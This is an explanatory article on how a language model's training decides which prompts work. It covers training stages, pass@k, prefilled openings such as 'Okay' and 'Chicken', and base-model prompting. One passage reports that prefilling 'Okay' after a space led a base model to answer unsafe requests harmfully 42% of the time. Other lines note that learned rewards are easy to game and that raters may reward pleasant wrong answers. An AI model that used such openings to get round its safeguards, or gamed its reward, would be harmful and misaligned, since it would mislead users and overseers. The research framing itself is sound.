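# How the right way to prompt a language model depends on how it was trained

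## What does it mean to elicit a model, and what training does a model go through?

In work on language models, elicitation is everything people do to get a model to show an ability. It includes the wording of a prompt and any solved examples in it, tools such as web search, the number of answers sampled, the amount of computing power used, and further training. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* uses the word this broadly because the institute looks for dangerous abilities, and a tester who elicits poorly will underestimate what people could do with the model.

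The best methods for eliciting a model have changed as training has changed. Users had to give early models the opening of a document, which the models then continued. Users can give chat models a role or ask them a direct question, and can give recent models a goal and a way to check whether they have reached it.

### A distribution over continuations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text $x$, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole continuation $y$ of $T$ tokens is therefore a product:

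$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

The following problem is adapted from one in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026), which traces the effect of prompts back to training data. If 834 pupils take music and they make up two-thirds of a school, how many pupils attend the school? Half of 834 is 417, and three times 417 is 1,251. Strictly speaking, the model has no single answer to this question. Some continuations end in 1,251, some end in 556 because they make the easy mistake of taking two-thirds of 834, and some run on into more exercises without reaching an answer.

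A prompt shifts probability among these continuations by changing $x$, without changing the model's weights (the numbers that training sets). Training changes the weights, which shifts the probabilities for every $x$ at once.

### What each stage of training rewards

**Pre-training** adjusts the model's weights to give more probability to the token that actually came next in a document. It produces the base model and usually takes most of the computing. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a detailed account of how six open models were made, reports that the largest was pre-trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. The training objective doesn't favour answering a question over continuing the page it appears on. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) shows this with a small base model, Ministral-3-8B.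 Given the line "List three causes of World War I.", the model continued as though the line came from a homework-help website, and the printed output contains user names, ID numbers and timestamps but no causes.

**Instruction tuning** keeps the same next-token objective but trains the model on requests followed by good responses. Usually only the response counts towards the loss. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an openly documented recipe from Amazon, uses a tuning set of about 9 million examples. Of its 44.5 billion tokens, 27 billion count towards the loss; the rest are user messages, system instructions and tool outputs. For the school problem, this stage makes the model more likely to write a worked solution and stop once it has reached an answer.

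**RLHF**, reinforcement learning from human feedback, needs people who can compare responses, which is often easier than writing them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors wrote demonstrations for instruction tuning, then ranked several model outputs for each of many further prompts. The researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, the language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more probable. The reward is predicted approval, so a clear and friendly solution that arrives at 556 could outscore a terse 1,251 if raters tended to like such answers. A common shortcut, direct preference optimization, drops the reward model and trains on pairs of better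 and worse answers, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains.

**RLVR**, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, closes that particular gap. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name for a method that gives a reward only when a program confirms the answer. In the mathematics part of Chang and colleagues' recipe, a checker compares the final answer with a reference. In the coding part, a sandbox runs the submitted program against up to 50 tests and returns 1 if all pass and 0 otherwise. For the school problem, an answer of 1,251 gets the reward and 556 gets nothing, however pleasant the explanation. The checker doesn't evaluate the reasoning before the answer, so training strengthens whatever intermediate text tends to come before correct answers.

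**Reinforcement learning on long tasks with tools** extends this from one answer to a sequence of actions. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes the model as changing from a generator of single responses to a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that makes repeated decisions. In one task from Chang and colleagues, the model must create a playlist of an artist's most popular tracks in a simulated music-streaming service. It calls tools that read and change a database, and when the episode ends, a program checks the database and gives a score of 1 or 0. Their software tasks take tens or hundreds of tool calls before the model gets its single score. The developers specify the end state but not how the model should reach it.

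### Ability, default behaviour and test score

Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-3 could summarise code and answer questions about it, but only with "more careful prompting". Given a plain instruction, it usually did not comply, even though it had the ability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) similarly distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is successfully showing it. An Alignment Forum post, *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, contrasts capabilities, as skills, with propensities, though its author admits to having no precise way of telling the two apart.

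One reason for the difficulty is that "the model can do it" always leaves out how the ability was elicited and how much effort that took. Further training counts as elicitation by the usual definition, so a developer could probably get almost any modern model to solve the school problem. A claim about ability is therefore only informative if it includes the effort needed to elicit it.

A test records only the result of one elicitation method with one grader. If the grader accepts only a number inside a box, a correct 1,251 in plain text scores zero. Format also matters for agents, which run in a harness, the software that gives a model its tools, instructions and a loop in which to act. After merging several specialised versions of their largest model, the K2 Team found gaps on unfamiliar harness formats and ran a final round of tuning on demonstrations to close them. Before that round, a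 test in one of those harnesses would have measured the model's familiarity with the format as well as its skill.

So a correct solution is stronger evidence about a model's ability than a wrong one. Barring luck or a leaked answer, a correct solution shows that the model can solve the problem. A wrong one may mean that the model can't solve it or that it was under-elicited, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

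### Pass@1 and pass@k

The score also depends on how many answers the tester draws. Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ is. If each answer to a problem is correct with probability $p$, and the draws are independent, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.25$, pass@4 is about 0.68 and pass@10 about 0.94.

Testers have to estimate $p$ from samples. OpenAI's *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives the standard estimator. Testers draw $n \geq k$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the share of all $k$-sized subsets that contain at least one correct answer.

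$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Suppose a model answers the school problem eight times and reaches the correct answer, 1,251, twice. Its estimated pass@1 is 2/8, or 0.25. There are 70 ways to pick four of the eight answers, and 15 of them contain no correct answer, so its estimated pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79. Putting 0.25 into the simpler formula gives 0.68, and the OpenAI paper shows that this formula gives underestimates on average. Both formulas require independent draws, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses. If the software always picks the most probable token, the eight answers will be nearly identical, and the extra seven will add nothing.

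A benchmark averages over many problems, and here the two measures can come apart completely. Imagine one model that gets every problem right a quarter of the time, and another that always solves a quarter of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 25%. At ten samples the first reaches 94% and the second is still at 25%. Pass@k at large $k$ is therefore closer to what a model can do at all, and pass@1 to what a user gets by default. (The user only profits from the higher figure with some means of recognising the correct answer. Where answers are easy to guess, a large $k$ also rewards guessing.)

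Chang and colleagues report both measures for their coding stage. Pass@1 rose from 68.6% to 75.9%, and pass@8 from 85.1% to 87.4%. Pass@1 probably rose more partly because training made the model more reliable at problems it could already solve sometimes. But pass@8 also had less room to rise, and the difference is smaller when measured by the share of failures removed, which was about 23% at one sample and about 15% at eight. For agents, *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) finds that trained models stay ahead of their base models as the number of samples grows, which looks more like new ability than like reliability alone.

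### One problem, four styles

*Context crafting* means writing the start of a document whose likely continuation is the wanted output. For the school problem, that could be a page from a textbook:

> Chapter 4. Finding the whole from a part
>
> Example 1. 30 pupils cycle to school, and they make up three-fifths of their year. How many pupils are in the year? Solution: One-fifth is 10 pupils, so the year has 50.
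>
> Example 2. 834 pupils take music, and they make up two-thirds of the school. How many pupils attend the school? Solution:

This text contains no request, but a base model can continue it with a correct solution because that is what tends to come next on such a page.

A *persona prompt* assigns a role and then asks:

> You are a mathematician who has taught fractions for twenty years. The 834 pupils who take music make up two-thirds of their school. How many pupils attend the school?

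*Evaluator-style questioning* gives the model no role and questions it as an examiner would question a candidate. The examiner asks a question and then follows up on the answer, for example with "Why did you divide by two before multiplying by three?", "Can you check the total by working backwards?" or "How confident are you, and where would a pupil be most likely to make a mistake?" Persona prompts and examiner's questions both depend on training that taught the model to respond to a user's text.

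*Task framing* states a goal, success criteria, tools and limits, and leaves out the method:

> Find how many pupils attend the school described in problem.txt and write the number to answer.txt. The task is complete when the file holds one whole number and two-thirds of that number is 834. You can run Python. Do not edit problem.txt.

This setup is far more than such a small sum needs. It becomes useful when the task takes hours and the person setting it could not list the steps in advance. It also closely resembles the episodes used in agent training, which have a stated task, tools and a check at the end.

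### A practitioner's account of the change

In *The Evolution of Prompts*, Andrew Mayne recounts much of this history from memory. He worked at OpenAI when only base models existed, and calls himself the company's first prompt engineer. He writes that asking these models to explain quartz worked badly, so he would instead write the heading and first lines of a science-journal article about quartz. "Write me a story" might get the reply "No, write it yourself", because people on the web sometimes respond that way. His "professor trick" was to write text in which the head of a chemistry department explains a topic to students, which produced a better explanation than a direct request did.

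According to Mayne, people then moved from prompting with patterns to giving instructions, as they would to a capable colleague, and later to describing the outcome they wanted. For example, someone who wants a game now specifies ten levels, a scoring system and rules a beginner can grasp in two minutes, and lets the model work out how to build it.

This is one person's testimony, without scores or controlled comparisons. Mayne's account of base models fits well with the homework-help page that Ministral produced. His claim that people should now describe outcomes and leave out steps is advice from experience and needs separate evidence. His scheme also has three phases, with roles and direct questions both under instructions, and his own examples don't separate the phases cleanly. The quartz prompt for a base model begins "You are an article", which is already a persona of a sort.

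### Overlapping stages and confounded comparisons

Real training runs also depart from this sequence, because many developers now insert a stage called mid-training, which continues next-token prediction on more selective data. The K2 Team included instruction-following data and records of agents at work in theirs. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, added instruction data and written-out reasoning, and *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a recipe that includes a small share of agent records. A base model from 2026 may therefore have seen a good deal of assistant-like text, and if it answers a question directly, it may have learned to do so from that text rather than from web pages.

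The order of the later stages also varies. Chang and colleagues run RLHF last, because a learned reward is easier to game than a checker. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) puts it before reinforcement learning on reasoning and on agent tasks. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that DeepSeek-R1, an influential reasoning model, went through supervised tuning and reinforcement learning twice, and that the second round of tuning used the best outputs from the first round of reinforcement learning.

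It is easy to misidentify the cause when a newer model responds differently to a prompt. Olmo 3.1 Think scores 96.2 on the MATH benchmark, while its predecessor, OLMo 2 Instruct, scores 49.2. Both have 32 billion parameters, so size cannot explain the gap, but the post-training and the data at every stage changed between them.

Some comparisons isolate the effect of training better. Ouyang and colleagues' raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, so the training method affected their preferences more than a hundredfold difference in size did, though what raters prefer is not the same as what a model can do. Chang and colleagues trained a model from the same base as the official GLM-4.5-Air and tested both in the same way. Theirs scored 76.9 against the official model's 33.6 on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, but the gap was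 much smaller on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge (75.6 against 73.9). Ettinger and colleagues released the base model together with separate versions trained to reason at length, to answer directly, or by reinforcement learning alone, so researchers can give them all the same prompt while holding size and pre-training fixed. As the K2 Team notes, few developers release the data and intermediate models that such comparisons need.

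## Why would training decide which prompts work?

The makers of Olmo 3 also released its training data and intermediate checkpoints, so other researchers can edit the data, retrain the model and see which prompts still work. Wang and colleagues did this, focusing on the first few tokens of the model's answer, which have a surprisingly large effect on the rest.

On the school problem, when Olmo-3-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, begins its reply with the word "Answer", it gives 1,002 and stops after five tokens. When the same model, with the same weights and question, begins with a blank line and "Okay", it restates the problem, works through it over 335 tokens and reaches 1,251.

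### Accuracy as an average over openings

Let $c$ be the opening of a response to a prompt $x$, and $y$ the rest of the response. The probability of the whole response is

$$p(c, y \mid x) = p(c \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, c)$$

The first factor is how likely the model is to open that way, and the second is how likely it is to continue with $y$ after that opening. Wang and colleagues study the second factor on its own by prefilling, which means they supply the opening and let the model write the rest, without changing any weights.

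Now write $a(x, c)$ for the chance that a response opening with $c$ ends in the correct answer. Summing over a set of openings that covers every case without overlap gives

$$P(\text{correct} \mid x) = \sum_c p(c \mid x)\, a(x, c)$$

A model's accuracy is the average of its accuracy after each possible opening of a response, weighted by the probability of that opening. Training or a better prompt can raise it just by making good openings more common, even if the model continues from each opening exactly as before.

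Wang and colleagues' counts provide a worked example. They sampled 2,000 answers from Olmo-3-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, without supplying the opening of the answer. Most answers began with a full stop added to the end of the prompt, followed by either a blank line or a single line break. The first two columns of numbers below are theirs. The last column is hypothetical and shows what happens when only the shares change.

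| Opening | Accuracy after it | Measured share | Assumed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop, blank line | 71.6% | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| Full stop, single line break | 24.8% | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| Anything else | 45.6% | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| **Overall accuracy** | | **41.5%** | **68.0%** |

With the measured shares, the average is 0.29 × 71.6 + 0.56 × 24.8 + 0.15 × 45.6, or 41.5%. With the assumed shares, it is 68.0%, a gain of more than 26 points, even though the model is no better at mathematics after any given opening.

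The differences in accuracy in this example may not be entirely due to the opening, because the model might write a blank line more often when a problem is easy. Two checks suggest that this isn't the main explanation. On the 340 problems where Olmo-3-7B wrote the blank line in only some of its answers, the answers with the blank line were correct 47 percentage points more often. When the researchers forced the blank line on every problem, accuracy was 76.6%, slightly higher than the figure in the table.

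### Finding a good opening without an answer key

Wang and colleagues searched for good openings with 30 practice problems and no reference answers. First they used beam search, which repeatedly extends the most probable beginnings by one token, to collect 20 openings of at most two tokens that the model was already fairly likely to produce. They then sampled 16 continuations for each opening on each problem and extracted the final answers. If $\hat{p}_c(a \mid x)$ is the share of those continuations that end in answer $a$, the disagreement among them is the entropy

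$$H = -\sum_a \hat{p}_c(a \mid x) \log_2 \hat{p}_c(a \mid x)$$

Sixteen identical answers give an entropy of 0 bits, and an even split between two answers gives 1 bit. The method discards any opening that too often leads to no answer, then picks the one with the lowest average entropy.

Agreement is only a stand-in for correctness, since a model can be consistently wrong. To test how well it works as one, the researchers scored 500 openings on MATH-500 against the correct answers. The opening their method had picked came eighth, 1.1 points behind the best.

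For Olmo-3-7B, this opening is a token containing a full stop and a blank line, followed by the token "Okay". Supplying these tokens raises accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%. A version of the same base model trained by reinforcement learning scores 75%. For Qwen3-14B, the opening is "Alright" followed by a comma, which raises accuracy from 72% to 87%, matching the score of its reinforcement-learning counterpart.

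The opening falls further short of reinforcement learning on harder problems. On AIME 2024, 30 problems from an American competition for strong school mathematicians, it raises Olmo-3-7B's score from 12% to 23%, but the version trained by reinforcement learning reaches 35%. The openings came from mathematics problems and don't always suit other work. "Alright" lowers Qwen3-14B's score on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, from 86% to 83%.

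Given 16 attempts per problem (pass@16), Olmo-3-7B solves 94.0% of MATH-500 without the opening and 95.4% with it. Almost all of the opening's 36-point gain at one attempt therefore comes from problems the base model could already solve some of the time.

The extra computation that comes with longer answers doesn't seem to explain why "Okay" helps. "Okay" does lengthen answers, from about 4,800 tokens on average to 6,700. But some other openings produce about twice as many tokens as "Okay" and score worse than no opening at all. When the researchers cut all answers to the same length, "Okay" was ahead at every limit from 1,000 tokens upwards. An unusual opening isn't enough either, since ten openings with randomly drawn tokens scored between 27% and 47%.

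Explicit advice did worse than a single word. The researchers used GEPA, a program that improves prompts with the help of a second language model and an answer key, to write openings. For Olmo-3-7B it wrote "Let's analyze the problem carefully", which scored 67%. For Qwen3-14B it wrote 64 tokens about structuring each step and checking the result, which scored 79%, compared with 87% for "Alright". GEPA was run only once per model, so a better sentence may well exist. Still, if prompts worked because of their content, we would expect a paragraph of sound advice to beat a word that contains none.

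### What reinforcement learning did to the openings

Reinforcement learning favours the same openings. It raised the probability of the blank line and "Okay" from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo-3-7B, and of "Alright," from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen3-14B. Wang and colleagues also compared the next-token predictions of each base model with those of its trained version, given the same preceding text. The predictions differed most at the first two tokens and were similar after that.

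To test whether this explains the gain in accuracy, they had one model write the opening and another finish the answer. The opening was everything up to the first blank line, plus the next two tokens.

| Opening written by | Rest written by | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7% |
| Base model | RL-trained model | 43.7% |
| RL-trained model | RL-trained model | 75.1% |
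| RL-trained model | Base model | 77.7% |

Accuracy changes by more than 30 points depending on the source of the opening, but almost not at all with the source of the rest. This resembles the worked example above, in which only the shares changed. The researchers also edited a single weight matrix in the base model's last layer until the model produced the opening 95% of the time on its own. This gave about the same accuracy as prefilling, with no reinforcement learning.

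Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Base models know how to reason, thinking models learn when* by activating reasoning mechanisms inside base models at suitable moments. Researchers disagree on the separate question of whether reinforcement learning also adds new ability, and the AIME scores are a reason not to settle it from MATH-500 alone.

### Turning "chicken" into a cue for reasoning

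Olmo's mid-training data may explain the effect of "Okay". It contains many synthetic reasoning traces, which are long worked solutions written by other models, and 83% of them begin with that word. This is only a correlation, so Wang and colleagues changed the data to test for a causal link.

They ran a shortened mid-training of 10 billion tokens three times, each time starting from Olmo-3-7B as it was at the end of pre-training. The first run used the original text. In the second, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" everywhere in the data. In the third, they kept this replacement and also edited a collection of short questions and answers, replacing the label "Question:" at the start of a paragraph with "Okay" and a comma. The order of the documents and the random seed were the same each time, so differences between the models should come from the edits.

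They then tested all three models on MATH-500, supplying the blank line and one of the two words.

| Opening supplied | Original data | "Okay" renamed "chicken" | Renamed, and "Okay" given to questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| "Okay" | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| "Chicken" | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |

Starting an answer with "Chicken" works badly for the model trained on the original data. Asked to factor an algebraic expression, it continues with a puzzle about chicken nuggets sold in sets of 6, 9 or 12. The model trained on the renamed data writes "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solves the problem. It still completes "A chicken is a" with "bird", so it has learned a new use of the word while keeping the ordinary one.

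"Okay" still worked after the renaming, even though the researchers had removed it from the mid-training data. It had already improved accuracy at the end of pre-training, and this earlier association probably survived. But the model became much less likely to write the word unprompted. After a blank line, the word's probability fell from 0.15 to about 5 in 10 million. After the third run, "Okay" no longer helped. Given the word, that model writes a new question with a short answer instead of solving the problem it was given, because that is what followed "Okay" in its latest training.

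Accuracy with no opening supplied also rose after the edits, from 13.8% to 23.3% and then 26.7%. The researchers don't establish why, but part of the reason may be that the edited models begin with a solution more often. This rise makes small differences between the columns hard to interpret, but it can't explain the 40-point gap between "Okay" and "Chicken" in the same model.

The accuracies are low because the runs were short. When the researchers applied the renaming to the full 100 billion tokens of mid-training, accuracy with "Chicken" reached 77%, compared with 18% for the unedited model. They repeated the experiment on SmolLM3-3B, a smaller model from another developer. When reasoning traces made up 10% of its final training data, the renaming raised accuracy with "Chicken" from 1.4% to 25.8%. When they made up 0.55%, the share the developer had used, accuracy rose from 1.1% to 11.7%.

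### "Think duck duck goose"

These experiments all put words into the model's answer, but users more often control the question. So the researchers also replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout the 10-billion-token mix. They then put either "Think step by step" or "Think duck duck goose" at the top of the prompt, without supplying the start of the answer.

In the unedited model, the real instruction scored 12% and the nonsense one, which describes no procedure, scored 6%. In the edited model, the real instruction scored 15% and the nonsense one 17%, so the two had become about equally effective.

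This result is weaker than the one for "chicken". All four scores are low, and the real instruction improved too, so part of the nonsense phrase's gain may come from the general improvement that the other edits also produced. The comparison between the two phrases is stronger evidence, because "duck duck goose" went from 6 points behind the real instruction to nearly 2 points ahead. But this could also mean that the wording of the first line no longer affected the edited model's performance. Testing a second nonsense phrase that never appeared in the edited data would have helped check this.

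### Models that already open well

If post-training already makes good openings likely, supplying one should add little, and the Olmo results fit this. The blank line and "Okay" raise the MATH-500 accuracy of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the chat version, from 92.1% to 93.7%. The accuracy of Olmo-3-7B-Think, the version trained to reason at length, goes from 96.5% to 96.4%.

The post-trained versions of Qwen3 have a switch for extended reasoning. When it is off, supplying "Okay" raises the 4-billion-parameter model from 84% to 92% and the 14-billion one from 87% to 93%, and roughly doubles the length of their answers. "Okay" changes nothing when the switch is on, so it seems to bring back some of the behaviour that is lost when the switch is off.

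The most informative case is a larger Olmo model, with 32 billion parameters, that Wang and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning using one fixed prompt. That prompt asks for a step-by-step solution with the answer on a last line beginning "Answer:". They also tested the model with a second prompt, which asks for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer. A person would read both prompts as the same request, with different rules for presenting the answer.

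| Olmo-3-32B on MATH-500 | Prompt used in training | Other prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 69.8% | 46.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 89.7% | 54.3% |
| After reinforcement learning, opening supplied | 89.8% | 92.4% |

Reinforcement learning added 20 points under the prompt used in training and 8 under the other prompt. Supplying the opening of the answer adds nothing under the training prompt but adds 38 points under the other, bringing the model slightly above its best score with the training prompt. The model therefore has the ability under both prompts, and training mostly changed how it begins its answers to the training prompt. Phrases such as "let me check" appear in 96% of its answers to that prompt and only 23% of its answers to the other.

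Post-training can tie a behaviour to the kind of prompt developers used during it, so a tester who words the same request differently may not see that behaviour. The model in this experiment saw only one prompt format during reinforcement learning. Training on varied formats should produce behaviour that carries over better to other prompts.

### Where no opening helps

The researchers found no useful opening for Llama-3.1-8B, a base model from Meta. With the prompt that had worked for Olmo, the grader could extract no answer from 94% of its responses, and the best opening they tried reached 2%. The model scored 19% with four worked examples in the prompt, and each of the openings they tried lowered that score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had extra pre-training on mathematical text, already wrote out solutions and scored 63% unaided, and the best opening added 3 points.

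Differences in training data could explain both results, as Wang and colleagues suggest, but they edited only the data of Olmo and SmolLM3. Both models were trained on synthetic reasoning traces, so many of which start with the same few words that they are an unusually favourable setting for finding an influential opening. In a model trained on more varied text, there might be no single opening with so much influence. Olmo-3-7B had also already been trained on long worked solutions in mid-training, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well a model trained only on ordinary web pages can reason.

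A third limit is that the reinforcement learning in the main comparisons started from the base model, without instruction tuning first. The researchers accept that post-training in several stages may add capabilities that no opening could bring out.

### Association or meaning?

These experiments support one of two explanations of why prompts work. The association explanation is that a prompt works because similar text came before the desired behaviour in training, whatever the words mean. The meaning explanation is that the model has learned to work out what a prompt means and act on it. If the meaning explanation is right, two prompts with the same meaning should work about equally well, and an irrelevant prompt shouldn't help.

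The "Chicken" result shows that an association can be sufficient. So does a test that kept the word the same and changed only the characters before it. Wang and colleagues gave Olmo-3-7B a set of unsafe requests and began its replies with "Okay" and a comma. When an ordinary space came before "Okay", 42% of the responses were harmful. When a full stop and a blank line came before it, 0.2% were. The second form resembles the start of a reasoning trace, and the model typically went on to consider what the user was asking. The two Qwen3 base models did not show this benefit, as one would expect if the effect depends on each model's training data.

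The result for "Hmm" is harder to explain this way. It opens only 13 of the 148,607 reasoning traces in Olmo's shortened mid-training mix, yet supplying it gives 30% on MATH-500, almost the same as "Okay". The word may have appeared in the middle of traces. But even before mid-training, the model continued "Hmm" with "I'm not sure what", so it had probably learned from ordinary text that people write "Hmm" when they are about to think something over. That is still an association, but it is close to knowing what the word means.

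The argument is older than chat models. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, tested it by having models decide whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote more than 30 templates to join the two sentences. Some described the task properly, some described a different task, some were irrelevant (one was about boiling bonito flakes for stock) and some added no words. Given a few training examples, models learned as fast with the irrelevant templates as with the proper ones. This was also true of GPT-3, which saw its examples in the prompt.

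With no examples in the prompt, the instruction-tuned model T0++ scored 78% both with a proper instruction and with the question "Is that grammatically correct?" All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that answered this question correctly would have said yes every time and scored about 53%.

But the prompts still affected performance. Templates without any added words did much worse, and the choice of words for the two possible answers had a large effect. Swapping "yes" and "no" lowered one small model's accuracy by 22 points. T0++, which was instruction-tuned on the most datasets, was the only model to show a significant difference between proper instructions and every other kind of template. So sensitivity to a prompt's meaning may come from training.

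In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) tested irrelevant prompts on newer models. They had a language model write system prompts unrelated to the task, rejected any that contained forbidden words (for mathematics, these included "number" and "calculate"), and kept the ones that scored best on practice questions. With Qwen3.5-27B, the irrelevant prompts averaged 73% over seven benchmarks, compared with 60% for the best of seven standard prompting methods and 68% for a program that optimises relevant prompts. On three smaller models, the irrelevant prompts scored about the same as the best alternative.

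The comparison with standard prompts is not quite fair, because the search chose among nearly a hundred candidates and the standard prompts weren't selected this way. Some of the baselines also look too low. Qwen3.5-27B scores only 33% on MATH-500 with the usual step-by-step instruction, while the smaller and older Qwen3-14B base model scores 72% in Wang and colleagues' tests with no opening supplied. Answers that reached the length limit, or that the grader failed to recognise, could explain some of that gap.

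Other tests by Batorski and colleagues show when a prompt's meaning matters. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, gibberish prompts raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy as much as readable irrelevant prompts did. But when the goal was to make the model always choose option A, readable prompts about being first succeeded nearly 100% of the time and gibberish 57%. When the goal was to make it answer every arithmetic problem with a prime number, asking for one worked 66% of the time, compared with 15% for the best irrelevant prompt. Many different texts can improve a model's answers in general, but getting one specific and unusual result seems to require a prompt that is at least loosely about it.

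Other studies change a prompt's form but keep its meaning. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) reports a 30% drop on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, when the options are labelled with Roman numerals instead of ordinary ones. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) deliberately made OLMo-2 models depend on form by training them on facts in which each type of fact always came in its own sentence pattern. The largest model then completed 93% of the facts correctly when synonyms replaced key words in the pattern. It also scored 93% when antonyms replaced them, although this should have changed the meaning completely. The synonym score fell to 42% when the pattern came from another type of fact.

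Random words broke the effect, so even this model was using more than grammar. The shortcut was also perfectly reliable in its training data, which isn't the case in ordinary training data. Shaib and colleagues found similar signs in GPT-4o, but they can't confirm what it was trained on. Their method also sorts prompt patterns by whether the model already answers them correctly, which would by itself produce some gap between the groups.

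Instruction tuning may make this kind of dependence stronger. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) banned a single punctuation mark or common word from models' answers. This made the answers of seven instruction-tuned models 14–48% less comprehensive. Base models showed no systematic loss under the same bans, which suggests that tuning had tied the tuned models' competence to a particular way of laying out an answer.

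Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that recent models are less sensitive to prompt wording than earlier work implied. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks and traced much of the apparent sensitivity to rigid scoring, which marks a correct answer wrong if it is worded unexpectedly.

This objection probably applies to some of the results above, but it doesn't refute Wang and colleagues' main finding. Their grader accepts mathematically equivalent answers, and the text of the solutions changes along with the score. Supplying "Okay" raises the share of Olmo-3-7B's answers that contain a checking phrase from 50% to 98%.

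The association account therefore better explains broad habits, such as whether a base model reasons at length before it answers, while the meaning account better explains responses to specific requests, especially in larger models with more instruction tuning. The two accounts overlap, because a model learns what instructions mean from the same training that gives it its associations. They differ mainly in how far they predict a prompt's effect will carry over to a new wording. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo shows that the effect may not carry over even when the new wording asks for the same thing.

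## How do you get good answers from a model that only continues text?

With a base model, context crafting has to make the wanted output a likely continuation and make other continuations unlikely. The second is often harder. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) explains that GPT-3's predictions cover the many different ways that everyone who might plausibly have written the prompt would continue it, rather than how one particular writer would.

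Most of these techniques date from 2020 and 2021, but researchers still use base models. Developers test them during pre-training to choose between data mixes. Base models are also useful for predicting what people will do. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) finds that base models match human behaviour better than their post-trained versions do in almost every direct comparison.

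### Ruling out the wrong continuations

Reynolds and McDonell's example is a prompt that begins "Translate French to English:" and then gives a French passage. The most common failure is that GPT-3 adds another French sentence, since nothing in the prompt shows that the passage has ended. A line break after the passage helps, but passages can run over several lines. Asking for a translation of "this French sentence" helps more, and so do quotation marks, though the passage might contain some of its own. The most reliable layout is one that a translation alone can sensibly complete:

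> French: Le train part à midi.
>
> English:

The last few characters of a prompt matter most when a tester reads answers directly from the model's probabilities. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) uses this method to compare the decisions of 120 pairs of base and post-trained models. When prompts ended in a JSON pattern (a structured data format), the base models gave about 90% of their probability to usable answers. With two looser endings, that share fell below 10%. A tester who compared only the usable answers with each other would then ignore more than 90% of the model's probability.

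### One translation task

Reynolds and McDonell tested how prompt layout affected French-to-English translation with Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3. The scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Prompt format | No examples | One example | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format from the GPT-3 paper, reproduced | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 |
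| "French: / English:" | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 |
| "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates…" | 32.9 | not tested | not tested |

The bare labels with no examples scored higher than the original format with ten. Adding ten examples to the bare labels barely raised the score, and adding one lowered it by nearly 6 points. The researchers read the outputs and found that Curie was treating the single example as an earlier part of the same story, so its content leaked into the translation. Several examples make it clearer that each pair is separate.

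This is only one task, and the results are more mixed than the Curie scores suggest. On Babbage, a smaller version, ten examples in the original format scored higher (25.1) than the bare labels (23.5). OpenAI had reported 38.3 for a model of about Curie's size with 64 examples, higher than any score in the table. Reynolds and McDonell couldn't run that many examples through the public interface, and their reproductions scored below OpenAI's published results for reasons they couldn't establish.

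### Do examples teach a task or point to it?

OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which compares prompts with no examples, one example, and many examples (typically 10 to 100). With more examples, accuracy on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, rose from 64.3% to 68.0% and then 71.2%. On CoQA, which asks a series of questions about a passage, the score rose from 81.5 to 84.0 and then 85.0. Many readers concluded that GPT-3 was learning the tasks from the examples.

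Reynolds and McDonell argue that the examples mostly *locate* a task the model has already learned. Ten pairs of sentences contain far too little French to teach anyone to translate, so the ability must come from pre-training. Likewise, in the quiz, an example about one fact rarely helps with a question about another, but the examples can show that the text is a quiz and that answers should be short.

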